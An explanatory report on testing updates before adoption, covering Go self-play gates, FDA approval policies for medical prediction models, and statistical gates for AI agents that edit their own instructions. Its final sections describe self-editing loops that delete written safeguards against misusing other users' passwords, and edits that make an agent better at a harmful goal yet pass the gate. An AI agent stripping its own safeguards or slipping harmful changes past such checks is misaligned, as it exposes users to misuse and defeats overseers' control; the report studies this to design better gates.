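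The volunteers behind SAI, another open Go project, tried training without a gate on small boards. They found the method robust, although the program's strength went up and down. Their test is closer to a direct comparison than the match between DeepMind's two programs, but their published summary gives no figures for the swings.

SAI's volunteers adopted a compromise in which each round of training produces about ten candidates and each candidate plays 50 games against the current network. The best candidate replaces the current network even if it won less than half its games. The volunteers expect such short matches to keep out very bad candidates, but not to identify the strongest. If all ten were as good as the current network, the top scorer would still win about 60 percent of its games by luck. SAI therefore plays further matches against several recent networks to estimate the chosen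 network's strength.

### Why updating without a test was affordable

The rules of Go give the result authority, in the sense used earlier, over who won, so a network cannot improve its result by describing its play favourably. A program without a gate still uses evidence about whether its moves work, because it trains on the same kind of result that the gate would count.

New evidence was also quick to gather. AlphaGo Zero needed about 0.4 seconds per move, and DeepMind could run many games at once. In the three-day run, the program played about 7,000 games against itself for every new network, so the 400 test games added little to the evidence from self-play.

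Further play tends to correct a bad update. If an update makes the network overrate a weak move in the corner, the network plays that move more often, and the side that plays it loses more often. Training on those losses lowers the network's estimate of the move. The search may correct the mistake sooner by finding a strong reply.

The damage is limited even before this happens. If a poor network generated one batch of 25,000 games in AlphaGo Zero, those games would make up 5 percent of the 500,000 that the learner samples from, and all of them would drop out after another 500,000 games. Nobody depends on the network during training, so the harm H in the break-even rule is mostly wasted computing time.

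Self-play corrects only the mistakes that the program can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that were trained to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and beat it. AlphaGo Zero's promotion test would probably have missed such a weakness, because the new network and the incumbent learned from much the same games and likely shared it. Beating the incumbent is good evidence of strength against similar players, but weaker evidence of strength against unfamiliar ones.

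### When a gate would matter again

A gate becomes useful again if further play stops correcting mistakes. For example, a software fault can corrupt the training data, so the learner trains on bad games and produces a network that generates more of them. In 2025, KataGo's developers released a fix for a numerical problem that could bias the data or crash the program. Even a loose gate can reject a network that a fault has badly weakened, which was the main reason some of Leela Chess Zero's volunteers wanted to keep one.

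A gate also matters more when evidence is expensive or slow. If each game's result took months to arrive, a poor network could generate games for a long time before the learner had the results to correct it. Testing would be slower too, but a small test could keep the poor network out of general use in the meantime.

If the game result is no longer reliable, the learner and a gate that relies on it can go wrong in the same way, so the gate needs different evidence. The Go project in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* trained its network to win by as many points as possible, but its gate counted only wins. A network that learned to take bigger risks for bigger victories could fail the gate if it won fewer games.

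The case for updating without a gate applies to training but not to choosing a version for people to use. A player who wants help analysing a game needs a network that is already strong, even if a weaker one may soon improve. KataGo's public training site therefore lists the latest network separately from the strongest one whose rating is well established. In April 2026, the latest was already starting to generate training games, while the strongest with a well-established rating had been uploaded in March. This way, the project could keep learning from new networks without recommending them untested. The ratings came from about 2 million games among various networks, compared with 93 million training games.

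## Updates to medical prediction models and their gradual decline

KataGo's developers can let an untested network generate training games because a bad one mostly wastes computing time, but a bad update to a medical program can harm patients. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, which examines brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts a specialist if it suspects one. Its manufacturer found that it detected 87 percent of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89 percent of patients without a blockage (its specificity).

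When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ContaCT in 2018, it approved only locked algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed later changes separately. A locked model cannot learn from the patients it sees, but a model that its manufacturer can change freely may get worse. The manufacturer may also have commercial reasons to change it, because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing, and customers may pay more for a supposedly improved version. Feng and colleagues looked for approval rules that would let a model learn without letting it get worse.

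### Small losses that add up

Some updates are meant to make a model simpler or cheaper, so the manufacturer only needs to show that the new version is not much worse. Drug companies do the same with a non-inferiority test. They choose a margin, the largest loss they will tolerate, and the new treatment passes if the evidence rules out a larger loss. They subtract the old treatment's result from the new one's, and the lower confidence bound of that difference must be above the negative of the margin.

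Suppose the margin is two percentage points of sensitivity, and the manufacturer of a program like ContaCT makes ten updates that each lower sensitivity by one point. If the regulator compares each version only with the one before it, every loss is within the margin. After ten updates, sensitivity has dropped from 87 to 77 percent, so the program misses 230 of every 1,000 patients with a blocked artery instead of 130.

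Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. More data would not prevent it, because the rule permits each of these losses. For example, successive versions might disagree on 5 percent of patients with blockages. If so, an update with a one-point loss would pass a test at the 5 percent significance level 80 percent of the time with about 3,100 patients with blockages, and more often with a larger sample.

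Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss. The third update would be three points below the original and, with enough data, would almost certainly fail. However, this rule does not protect later gains, and neither does the fixed baseline in Thomas and colleagues' treatment policies. If earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 92 percent, a new version at 86 percent could still pass because it would be only one point below the original.

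Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it loses no more than the margin on any measure and improves at least one. Bio-creep can still occur under this stricter rule. With a margin of five points, one update could lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25, and the next could raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5. Both updates are acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

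### Two policies that limit bad approvals

In Feng and colleagues' model of the approval process, the manufacturer proposes a new version at each step, such as once a month. The manufacturer can use everything it has learned so far, and its proposals may be harmful. New patient data with confirmed diagnoses also arrive at each step, and the approval policy uses them to test the proposed versions. The policy drops any version that has not passed after a set number of steps.

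The simplest policies keep the first version forever or approve every update. Two others test each candidate at the 5 percent level against either the first version or the latest approved one. Neither limits the errors that build up over repeated tests, so Feng and colleagues designed two policies that do.

The first policy, aACP-BAC, limits the bad approval count. ("aACP" stands for automatic algorithm change protocol.) An approval is bad if the new version is not an acceptable update to every version approved before it. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of W steps at or below a chosen limit, α. It works as follows:

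1. The policy gives each candidate a share of α to use as its significance level. The shares of all tests that count towards the current window may not add up to more than α.
2. It compares the candidate with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. Because the candidate must pass them all, each comparison can use the candidate's full share.
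3. It repeats the comparisons as more patient data arrive, dividing the share among these repeated looks, until the candidate passes or its time runs out.

In the example of ten one-point losses, this policy would compare the third update with both the second update and the original, so the small losses could not keep adding up.

The other policy, aACP-BABR, allows more bad approvals if the model is also making proven progress. It measures progress by counting benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has been shown to be no worse than the previous benchmark on any measure and better on at least one. Within a window, the policy ensures that

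expected bad approvals / expected value of (1 + new benchmarks) ≤ α.

If α is 0.2 and there are no new benchmarks, the policy allows 0.2 expected bad approvals. With two new benchmarks, it allows 0.6. The policy limits false benchmarks in the same way. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable updates to each other.

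### When the testing allowance runs out

Each test uses up part of the limit α, and once none is left, the policy cannot approve any more updates, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. Suppose α is 0.2 and a manufacturer tests one candidate each month at a significance level of 0.02. After ten months, the limit is used up. The eleventh candidate would have to be tested at a significance level of zero, which no candidate can pass, however strong the evidence that it would detect many more strokes.

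Using less of the error allowance on each test would make it last longer, but the stricter tests would miss more improvements. A later section covers schedules for dividing an allowance over an unlimited series of tests.

aACP-BAC avoids alpha-death by using a limited window. Once a test is far enough in the past, its share returns to the allowance. With a 15-month window, the manufacturer in the example would have to wait a few months and could then test again. The price is a weaker guarantee, since the limit applies to each window separately and bad approvals can still add up over many windows. aACP-BABR can also earn extra allowance from new benchmarks, so a manufacturer whose models keep improving can test more generously.

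Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no fully automatic policy of this kind can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles updates in between.

### Bad approvals and missed gains

Feng and colleagues ran each of their simulations 50 times, with a five-point margin, a 15-step window and α set at 0.2. They used four patterns of proposals:

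- **Decline:** each candidate is 2.5 points worse than the version in use on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other.
- **Ups and downs:** candidates improve for 15 steps, then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.
- **Retraining:** the manufacturer retrains the same kind of model on a growing set of patient data.
- **Large gains:** each candidate is about four points better than the version in use on both measures.

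The table shows sensitivity in percent. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Decline, at the end | Ups and downs, at the end | Retraining, average over the run | Large gains, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Test against the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
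| Test against the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

In the declining series, the policy that tested updates only against the latest version led to bio-creep. It approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points. It averaged 1.18 bad approvals in its worst 15-step window. The two controlled policies approved about one update each and averaged no bad approvals.

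Testing updates against the first version did badly in the series with ups and downs. Because the first version was weak, almost any update could pass, and the policy approved about 42. It averaged up to 6.3 bad approvals in a window and lost much of the earlier improvement. Across all four patterns, the controlled policies never averaged more than 0.04 bad approvals in a window, below the 0.2 that aACP-BAC allowed.

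The caution of the controlled policies delayed good updates. In the retraining series, the first model had learned from very few patients and performed poorly, so each delay kept a poor model in use longer. Average sensitivity was almost ten points lower under these policies than under immediate approval. They eventually caught up, because the gap between the newest candidate and the version in use grew until even a strict test could detect it. By the end, every policy that allowed updates had reached at least 95 percent.

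When the gains were large, all the policies that allowed updates again finished with almost the same sensitivity, about 80 percent. The paper's text mentions a 4 percent gap between two of the final models, but its table shows none. The controlled policies took longer to reach that level, and aACP-BABR was slightly faster than aACP-BAC because it earned extra allowance.

In the three series that included real improvements, average sensitivity was slightly lower with aACP-BAC than with testing against the latest version, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. In the declining series, it was 2.3 points higher on average, and the gap had grown to 6.3 points by the end. How much aACP-BAC would help in practice depends on how often real manufacturers propose versions that slowly get worse, which simulations cannot measure.

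### When the old model also gets worse

In the examples so far, the patient population has not changed, so keeping the old version has been safe. Feng and colleagues also tried a population that changed in cycles, with candidates that were worse on average than the version in use but better at certain times. aACP-BAC mistakenly approved some of them. At the end of the run, sensitivity averaged 63 percent, compared with 77 percent for the first version, although the average gap over the whole run was only 2.5 points.

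Refusing every update is also unsafe if the locked model is losing accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), examined records from 2009 to 2019 covering more than 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The average loss of a locked model that predicted deaths in hospital, a measure of its prediction errors, rose from 0.08 to 0.10. This decline in performance is D in the break-even rule, and it lowers the threshold for accepting a candidate update.

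Feng's method, learning-to-approve (L2A), adds another default, which is to decline to make a prediction at a fixed penalty δ. The hospital might then refer the patient to a specialist or order more tests. Declining to update and declining to predict are thus separate choices, and the system can decline to predict when neither the old model nor the new one is good enough.

L2A also doesn't commit to a single approval rule. It runs several side by side, from always abstaining to approving every new version at once, and learns which works best:

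1. Each rule decides how much weight to give each version of the model and how much to give abstention. The rules exclude versions whose loss, on a cautious estimate, exceeds δ by more than a small margin.
2. L2A combines these decisions according to how much it currently trusts each rule. The system then either abstains or predicts with a weighted average of the approved versions.
3. When the patients' outcomes are known, L2A multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

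Suppose three rules start with equal weight. Always abstaining has a loss of 0.10 per step, careful testing 0.08 and approving everything 0.20. With λ at 1.6, about the value in Feng's simulations, the weights after ten steps are 39, 53 and 8 percent. If the population then changed so much that every version did badly, the weight would move towards abstaining.

Feng proves that, with a suitable choice of λ, the expected average loss over the whole period is at most δ + ε, where ε is a chosen margin. The proof allows the population to change in response to the system's decisions, but the change at each step must stay within a known limit. In the simulations, ε was 60 percent of δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 60 percent higher than that of a system that always abstained. The simulated losses were much lower than this upper limit.

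Feng simulated four situations, each with 50 steps and 75 new patients per step. Repeated significance tests worked well when the population was stable but badly when it changed just after each approval. MarkovHedge, an existing method designed for hostile conditions, did the opposite. A version of L2A with 12 rules matched or beat the best fixed rule in all four situations. This version abstained more over time when changes kept undermining new models, and less when the population was stable.

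A simulated manufacturer retrained its model on the hospital records every three months, using the previous two years of data. Approving every version immediately gave the lowest average loss, about 0.075, while L2A and repeated significance tests both averaged about 0.08. L2A gradually shifted its weight towards approving everything, as caution proved unnecessary here. Feng still considers immediate approval too risky as a fixed policy, because nobody could have known in advance that the retrained models would be good. The hospital had shifted the dates in its records to protect privacy, which may have hidden some of the real change over time.

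A second test used Yelp reviews, which have exact dates. A locked model that predicted star ratings from the text had an average error of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 ten years later. Feng had set the penalty for abstaining at 1, so by the end the locked model scored worse than abstaining every time. Repeated significance tests gave the best results, and L2A did almost as well.

L2A abstains more crudely than Chow's rule, which declines the cases where the system is least confident. L2A abstains on a random share of patients, so it may refer an easy case and answer a hard one. The fixed cost δ may also be unrealistic, because a busy specialist can see only so many referrals before other patients have to wait.

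Both of Feng's approaches require confirmed diagnoses for a representative group of patients, which can be hard to obtain. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for early cancer whose accuracy may take up to 30 months to establish. A positive result may also change what patients and doctors do, which can make it impossible to find out whether the prediction was right.

### Predetermined change control plans

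Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to get approval for future changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The agency's current advice is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is not legally binding. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

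- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make and how the changed device should perform.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change. This includes how it will manage data and retrain the model, and the criteria a new version must meet, which it sets in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

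The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make. It says test data should be independent of the data used to build the model and should generally come from different sites. The law also lets the agency require manufacturers to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

One legal requirement helps to limit bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market after their manufacturers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version authorised before any changes under that plan, so a series of small losses in the older device's performance cannot lower the standard for the new one. The standard could still slip if each new device were slightly worse than the last and then became the comparison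 for the next.

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or about 17 percent, had such a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

A published example from July 2026 shows how a plan works in practice. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when any of these is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

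The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the original. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to 3.7). The plan allowed a loss of up to ten points on either measure, so the new version passed easily. Feng and colleagues' rule would also have required convincing evidence of an improvement on at least one measure, which these results do not provide.

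A ten-point margin is wide for a device that detects only 41 percent of cases. With a loss of that size, it would miss about a quarter of the patients it now finds. But the plan also required sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent, the same minimums the original had to meet. Fixed minimums limit how far performance can decline, even if each later version is compared only with the one before it.

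The manufacturer had also used the 300 patients to validate the original version. The developers did not train either version on them, and using the same patients for both makes the comparison more precise. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a new, independent test.

The European Union may adopt similar plans for medical devices. An update there can trigger a new assessment, and manufacturers often leave their models unchanged to avoid the expense. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the change would help only with updates a manufacturer can foresee when it first applies. If a model declines for an unexpected reason, the repair may still need a full review, and patients may depend on the declining version in the meantime.

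## Agents that edit their own instructions: statistical tests before a change is kept

An AI agent that edits its own instructions can go through dozens of proposed changes in a single run, often testing them on only a few dozen tasks. By comparison, a maker of medical software may propose a new version once a month and test it on hundreds of patients. The agent's editing process usually runs unattended, so the test for accepting a change may be the only check on it.

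### The keep-if-better loop

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. The agent's underlying model stays the same, and only its skill document, the guidance it reads before each task, changes. A second model studies the agent's scored attempts and proposes adding, deleting or replacing some of the text. The agent then tries a separate set of tasks with the edited document, and the edit stays only if the score is strictly higher than before. This is called the greedy rule, and it can work well. SkillOpt was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of task, model and software tested.

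*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a comparison of self-editing methods, describes one that checks only that a new document is not empty and differs from the current one before saving it. In the general model that Chen, Feng and colleagues present in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent can choose not to update at any step. A greedy loop makes that choice only when the score fails to rise.

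### How lucky edits build up

As calculated earlier, the greedy rule adopts a worthless edit that changes the result on 8 of 40 tasks about 36 percent of the time. A run with 30 such edits would adopt about 11 of them. Testing on more tasks does not lower this rate. With 80 tasks and 16 changed results, it rises to 40 percent because exact ties become rarer.

A larger set does help the greedy rule reject harmful edits. If each changed result has only a 40 percent chance of being an improvement, the rule adopts the edit 17 percent of the time with 8 changed results and about 9 percent of the time with 32.

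Harmful edits that pass also look like improvements. Hu and Tang give a formula for this effect. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measured change is typically off by 5 points in either direction. The edit passes about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, its measured gain averages 2.6 points. The log of a greedy loop therefore shows a gain at every promotion, even if the agent is getting worse. Reusing the same tasks in every round distorts the scores further.

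### PACE: betting on each disagreement

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a gate that tests each candidate with a series of imaginary bets:

1. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same task, so neither benefits from an easier one.
2. If both succeed or both fail, the gate discards the task as a tie. Otherwise it records w = 1 if only the candidate succeeded and w = 0 if only the incumbent did.
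3. The gate starts with a wealth E of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on the candidate winning each disagreement. After each one, the new wealth is E(1 + λ(2w − 1)).
4. The gate promotes the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the target is 20.

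| Wins | Losses | Wealth | Promote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | Not yet |
| 7 | 0 | 17.1 | Not yet |
| 8 | 0 | 25.6 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 8.5 | Not yet |
| 9 | 1 | 19.2 | Not yet |
| 10 | 1 | 28.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 | Not yet |

Eight straight wins are enough. If the candidate loses once before reaching the target, it needs ten wins.

The test works because a candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins, on average, at most half the disagreements. The bets are then fair at best, so the average wealth never exceeds its starting value of 1. If the wealth reached 20 more than one time in 20, the average would be above 1. Such a candidate therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 and passing.

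This limit holds however often the gate checks the results, a property called anytime validity. An ordinary paired test, such as McNemar's, counts the wins among the disagreements after a number of tasks fixed in advance. If a gate ran that test after every task and stopped at the first p-value below 5 percent, a worthless candidate would pass given enough tasks. But anytime validity makes the test stricter. A candidate can pass McNemar's test with five straight wins, which a worthless one would get 1 time in 32, while PACE requires eight.

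PACE can miss useful improvements. An edit needs at least eight wins to pass, which is a fifth of a 40-task set, so an edit that truly raises accuracy by 5 points has little chance. A larger set helps only some edits. With a stake of λ = 0.5, the wealth tends to grow only if the edit wins more than 63 percent of the disagreements. An edit that wins 60 percent would fail more than half the time even with unlimited tasks. A stake of 0.2 would work better for that edit, but reaching the target would take at least 17 straight wins.

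### Experiments with PACE

ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solving school mathematics problems. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to the instructions. The gate used 40 problems, and an audit on 120 other problems estimated the true effect of each promoted edit. A promotion counted as false if the audit showed no gain and as harmful if it showed a loss.

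In a controlled experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so removing it was one large, known improvement among many ordinary edits. The table shows averages over five runs for the two larger models. It leaves out the smallest, which could not solve the problems even without the planted instruction.

| Model | Gate | Promotions per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy |
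|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

In every run, PACE promoted the real improvement and nothing else. It also needed about 18 percent fewer test problems than the greedy rule because it could stop early. The greedy rule's gain on the larger model varied so much between runs that ZayxShawn does not treat the 20-point difference as established. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE.

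ZayxShawn found that PACE detected the planted improvement with α anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10 and with sets of 20 to 80 problems. But the improvement was very large. A gain of 57 points means about 11 net wins even in a set of 20, so we can infer little from this result about ordinary edits.

In a milder version of the experiment, the planted instruction only discouraged the model from reasoning. Removing it was worth about 18 points, or roughly seven net wins in 40 problems. This was a harder test because a gain that small is close to the limit of what PACE can detect. PACE gained 14 points with no false promotions. The greedy rule gained the full 18, but 17 percent of its promotions were harmful.

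In a second experiment, no large improvement was available, and randomness in the models' answers meant the same prompt could score differently each time. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72 to 100 percent were false according to the audit. PACE made at most about one promotion in three runs. Under the greedy rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The middle one lost 3.1 on average, but the results varied too much to be sure the loss was real, and the largest lost nothing. These figures come from only three runs per model. A gate that rejected every edit would also have avoided the losses, so only the controlled experiment shows that PACE can detect an improvement.

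PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so false promotions can still add up over a run unless the gate also has an error budget. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate was fixed before the test and the tasks are fresh. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if a loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses tasks.

### PACE on newer models

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared PACE with the greedy rule on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The agents could edit their memory and workflow as well as their prompts. They answered questions that require several documents (HotpotQA) or reasoning about a passage (DROP), and wrote programs (APPS). Each figure is an average over five runs of 30 rounds.

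| Task and model | Gain, greedy | Gain, PACE | Real improvements accepted, greedy | Real improvements accepted, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 40% | 13% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 58% | 16% |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 60% | 7% |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 56% | 5% |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 51% | 5% |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38% | 4% |

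PACE outperformed the greedy rule in two of the six settings. Its average gain across all six was 22.4 points, compared with 23.6 for the greedy rule. PACE accepted only about 8 percent of the real improvements but achieved 95 percent of the greedy rule's gain, probably because a few large improvements account for most of the total.

Between 35 and 65 percent of the greedy rule's promotions brought no gain, compared with at most 7 percent for PACE. In a typical run, the greedy rule also caused the agent's true performance to fall temporarily 3 to 8 points below an earlier peak, while under PACE it hardly fell.

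Hu and Tang looked for lasting damage from the greedy rule and did not find it. Their exploratory runs had suggested that greedy loops made an agent worse at sorting bank customers' questions. They then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance. After eight greedy runs with 16 test questions, average accuracy was 0.6 points below its starting level, which was within the margin of error, and four of the eight agents had not become worse.

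Like the significance test described earlier, two other cautious gates in this study did not help. One chose a candidate on half the test questions, confirmed it on the other half, and finished 1.6 points below the greedy rule on average. The other set its threshold from earlier pilot runs and finished 2.1 points below. Both differences could be due to chance.

The greedy rule clearly adopts many useless edits, but these results make it doubtful that it usually leaves an agent worse off than a stricter gate would. A strict gate is easier to justify when an agent is serving users while it edits itself, because a temporary setback then affects them.

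### SAGE: a higher price for breaking what works

Wang and colleagues designed SAGE for the same loop as SkillOpt. As described earlier, it compares the two versions task by task and can count a regression, a solved task that the candidate breaks, λ times as heavily as a win. With w wins and ℓ regressions, SAGE abstains unless the candidate meets three conditions:

- The weighted gain, w − λℓ, is positive. Here λ is at least 1 and has no connection with the stake in PACE.
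- The wins' share of the disagreements is above the break-even share, λ/(1 + λ), by more than chance would plausibly explain.
- The candidate breaks no more than a set fraction of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

With λ = 1, as the first section showed, a candidate with five wins and three regressions does not pass, while one with eight wins and no regressions does. A candidate with 18 wins and 10 regressions also has a net gain of eight, so the greedy rule treats it like the eight-win candidate. SAGE rejects it because a worthless edit would do at least that well 9 percent of the time.

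Raising λ to 2 makes the break-even share two thirds. The five-to-three record now has a weighted gain of 5 − 6 = −1, while eight to none still passes, because an edit exactly at break-even would do that well only 3.9 percent of the time. PACE has a similar weight built in. With its usual stake, about 1.7 wins offset one loss, which gives the 63 percent threshold mentioned earlier.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy rule in 20 settings, using four models on five sets of tasks. Both gates received edits from the same SkillOpt optimizer and had the same budget. The regression rate is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. SAGE's rate was lower than the greedy rule's in 19 settings and equal in the other. SAGE also had the higher final score in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4.

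| Tasks | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 36.5% | 0% | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 42.8% | 0% | 32.9 | 45.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.6 | 72.9 |

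### Why caution cost nothing in these tests

SAGE never did worse than the greedy rule, even though a stricter gate should miss some improvements. Wang and colleagues explain that the greedy rule did the most damage on LiveMath and OfficeQA, so SAGE had the most to prevent there. Keeping bad edits out can also give later edits a sounder document to build on.

This explanation fits only part of the data. With DeepSeek-V4, SAGE gained more on ALFWorld than on SpreadsheetBench, even though the greedy rule rarely broke anything on ALFWorld. Both gates had the same regression rate in only one setting, GLM-5.2 on SearchQA, and SAGE still finished 8 points ahead there. Preventing regressions cannot explain that lead, but rejecting lucky edits might.

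Tuning may also have helped SAGE. The greedy rule is SAGE with λ, the significance level and the cap on regressions all set to 1, so it had nothing to tune. Wang and colleagues chose SAGE's values for these three settings using held-out data, separate from the final test. The results tables don't include margins of error or the number of edits each gate adopted, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

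The effect of a strict test also depends on the proposed edits. In Hu and Tang's runs, where the starting instruction was easy to improve, a strict test missed much of the available gain. SAGE's edits apparently included either large improvements that passed the test easily or many harmful changes. A strict test sacrifices little gain in those conditions, but a designer would have to know the mix of edits in advance to rely on that.

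### Safeguards that back each other up

Even a perfect statistical test can show only that the score has truly risen. In an experiment in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), the score on some tasks measured success at a harmful goal, so an edit that made the agent better at causing harm could pass the test. Chen and colleagues note more generally that success on a task shows an update is useful but is not enough to authorise its wider use.

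So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, describe a loss that can escape a gate even if it checks for harm. They gave an agent notes containing login details for several apps. Some of the tasks were traps, in which the notes held another user's password. Four written safeguards protected against misuse:

- Each note names the person it belongs to.
- The agent may use a password only if it matches the one on record for the person who made the request.
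- After logging in, the agent checks whose account it has opened.
- The agent must never act on another person's account.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two safeguards was enough on its own to prevent the harm. If an edit deletes one of them, the agent behaves almost exactly as before. So and colleagues call such a deletion masked. The deletion still reduces the agent's margin, which is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would raise the harm rate in trap tasks above 5 percent. The full set had a margin of 2.

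A check for harm is unlikely to detect a masked deletion. In the experiments, these deletions caused new harm in only 1.6 percent of trap tasks. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four trap tasks, so the check would reveal new harm in about 6 percent of decisions.

The gate therefore decides mainly on task success. So and colleagues model its decision with z = g√n/σ, where g is the deletion's average effect on success, n is the number of tasks and σ is the typical variation in the difference on a single task. The probability that each gate accepts the deletion is approximately

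greedy: Φ(z), paired test at the 5 percent level: Φ(z − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If a safeguard has no effect on success, z is zero. The greedy rule then accepts its deletion about half the time, or somewhat less because it rejects ties, and the paired test accepts it about 5 percent of the time. This is what So and colleagues call drift. If a safeguard slows the agent down, deleting it brings a real gain, which they call selection, and a larger batch makes the deletion more likely to pass. With a gain of 10 points and σ = 0.5, for example, the paired test would accept the deletion 23 percent of the time with 20 tasks, 35 percent with 40 and 71 percent with 120.

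### Experiments on masked erosion

So and colleagues ran 411 loops, and in 393 of them the proposed change in every round was to delete one safeguard. The password safeguards had little effect on success, so chance decided most of the outcomes. The greedy rule accepted 48 percent of the proposed deletions, and the paired test accepted 4 percent. The table shows the state of the agent after up to eight rounds, with six loops per gate. Its last column shows how often Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, committed misuse in trap tasks when given the final instructions.

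| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average margin left | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, plus a check of all traps in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, plus 120 extra harm tests | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Extra harm tests kept the agent safe with its original model but did not preserve overlapping safeguards. The weaker model relied mainly on the notes naming their owners, so it misused passwords when that safeguard was gone. In one loop, the final instructions led to misuse in 2.5 percent of runs with the original model and 57.5 percent with the weaker one. Two stronger models misused passwords in at most 5 percent of runs with the same instructions. The danger therefore arises mainly when an operator moves the instructions to a weaker model, perhaps to save money, without retesting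 them.

The paired test did well here largely because it rejected almost everything. It would accept an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points only 8 percent of the time, while the greedy rule would accept it 96 percent of the time. Loosening the significance level to 20 percent would raise the paired test's acceptance rate for that edit to 54 percent, but the test would also accept 17 percent of the masked deletions.

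The paired test did much worse when safeguards kept the agent from completing ordinary tasks. In a second environment, the agent cleared old files from a simulated computer service and had only three steps per task. DeepSeek completed every ordinary task without safeguards but only 30 percent with all four. The paired test lost protection in 7 of 12 loops in this environment, compared with 11 of 12 for the greedy rule.

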